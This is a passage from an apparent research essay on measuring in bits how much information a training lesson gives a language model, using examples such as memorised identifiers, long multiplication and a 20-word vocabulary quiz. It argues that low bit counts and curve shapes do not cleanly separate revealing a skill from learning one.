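The information argument is very strong for arbitrary facts. Each identifier in Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's study was one of 39,354, so specifying one takes about 15 bits and specifying 400 takes about 6,000. A model that recited 400 identifiers after a lesson that supplied 1.8 bits would need to have known them already.

A rule can be much shorter than the list of answers it gives. The instructions for long multiplication fit on a page but work for any multiplication problem. The number of bits the page supplies also depends on its reader, since someone who can already add, carry and multiply single digits needs only the order of the steps. A low bit count therefore shows that the model needed little new information, either because it already had the skill or because it had all the parts. The model trained without Rust probably had the parts, since it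 knew other programming languages. Large models may be especially good at building on such parts, which is one possible reason why the 29 solutions in *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* helped the largest model most.

The shape of the curve also doesn't show whether training revealed an ability or built it. It mostly shows whether the model was missing one thing or many. In the quiz on 20 words, the bits per example rise at first because the model has 20 separate things to learn. If it already gave the right meaning of every word a probability of 50%, each unpractised word would take 1 bit instead of 2. The total would be halved, but the curve would still rise and then fall. By the proposed test the model would be learning something new, although it already had half of what it needed. If a model instead worked out an entirely new rule from one example, its curve would fall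 from the start.

The number of bits doesn't give a clear dividing line between choosing a rule and learning one either. Choosing among eight equally likely rules takes 3 bits, among a thousand about 10, and among a million about 20.

A model that knew 15 of the 20 words and had never seen the other five would absorb 10 bits, compared with 40 for a model that knew none. The count is a quarter as large because the lesson built only a quarter of the vocabulary.
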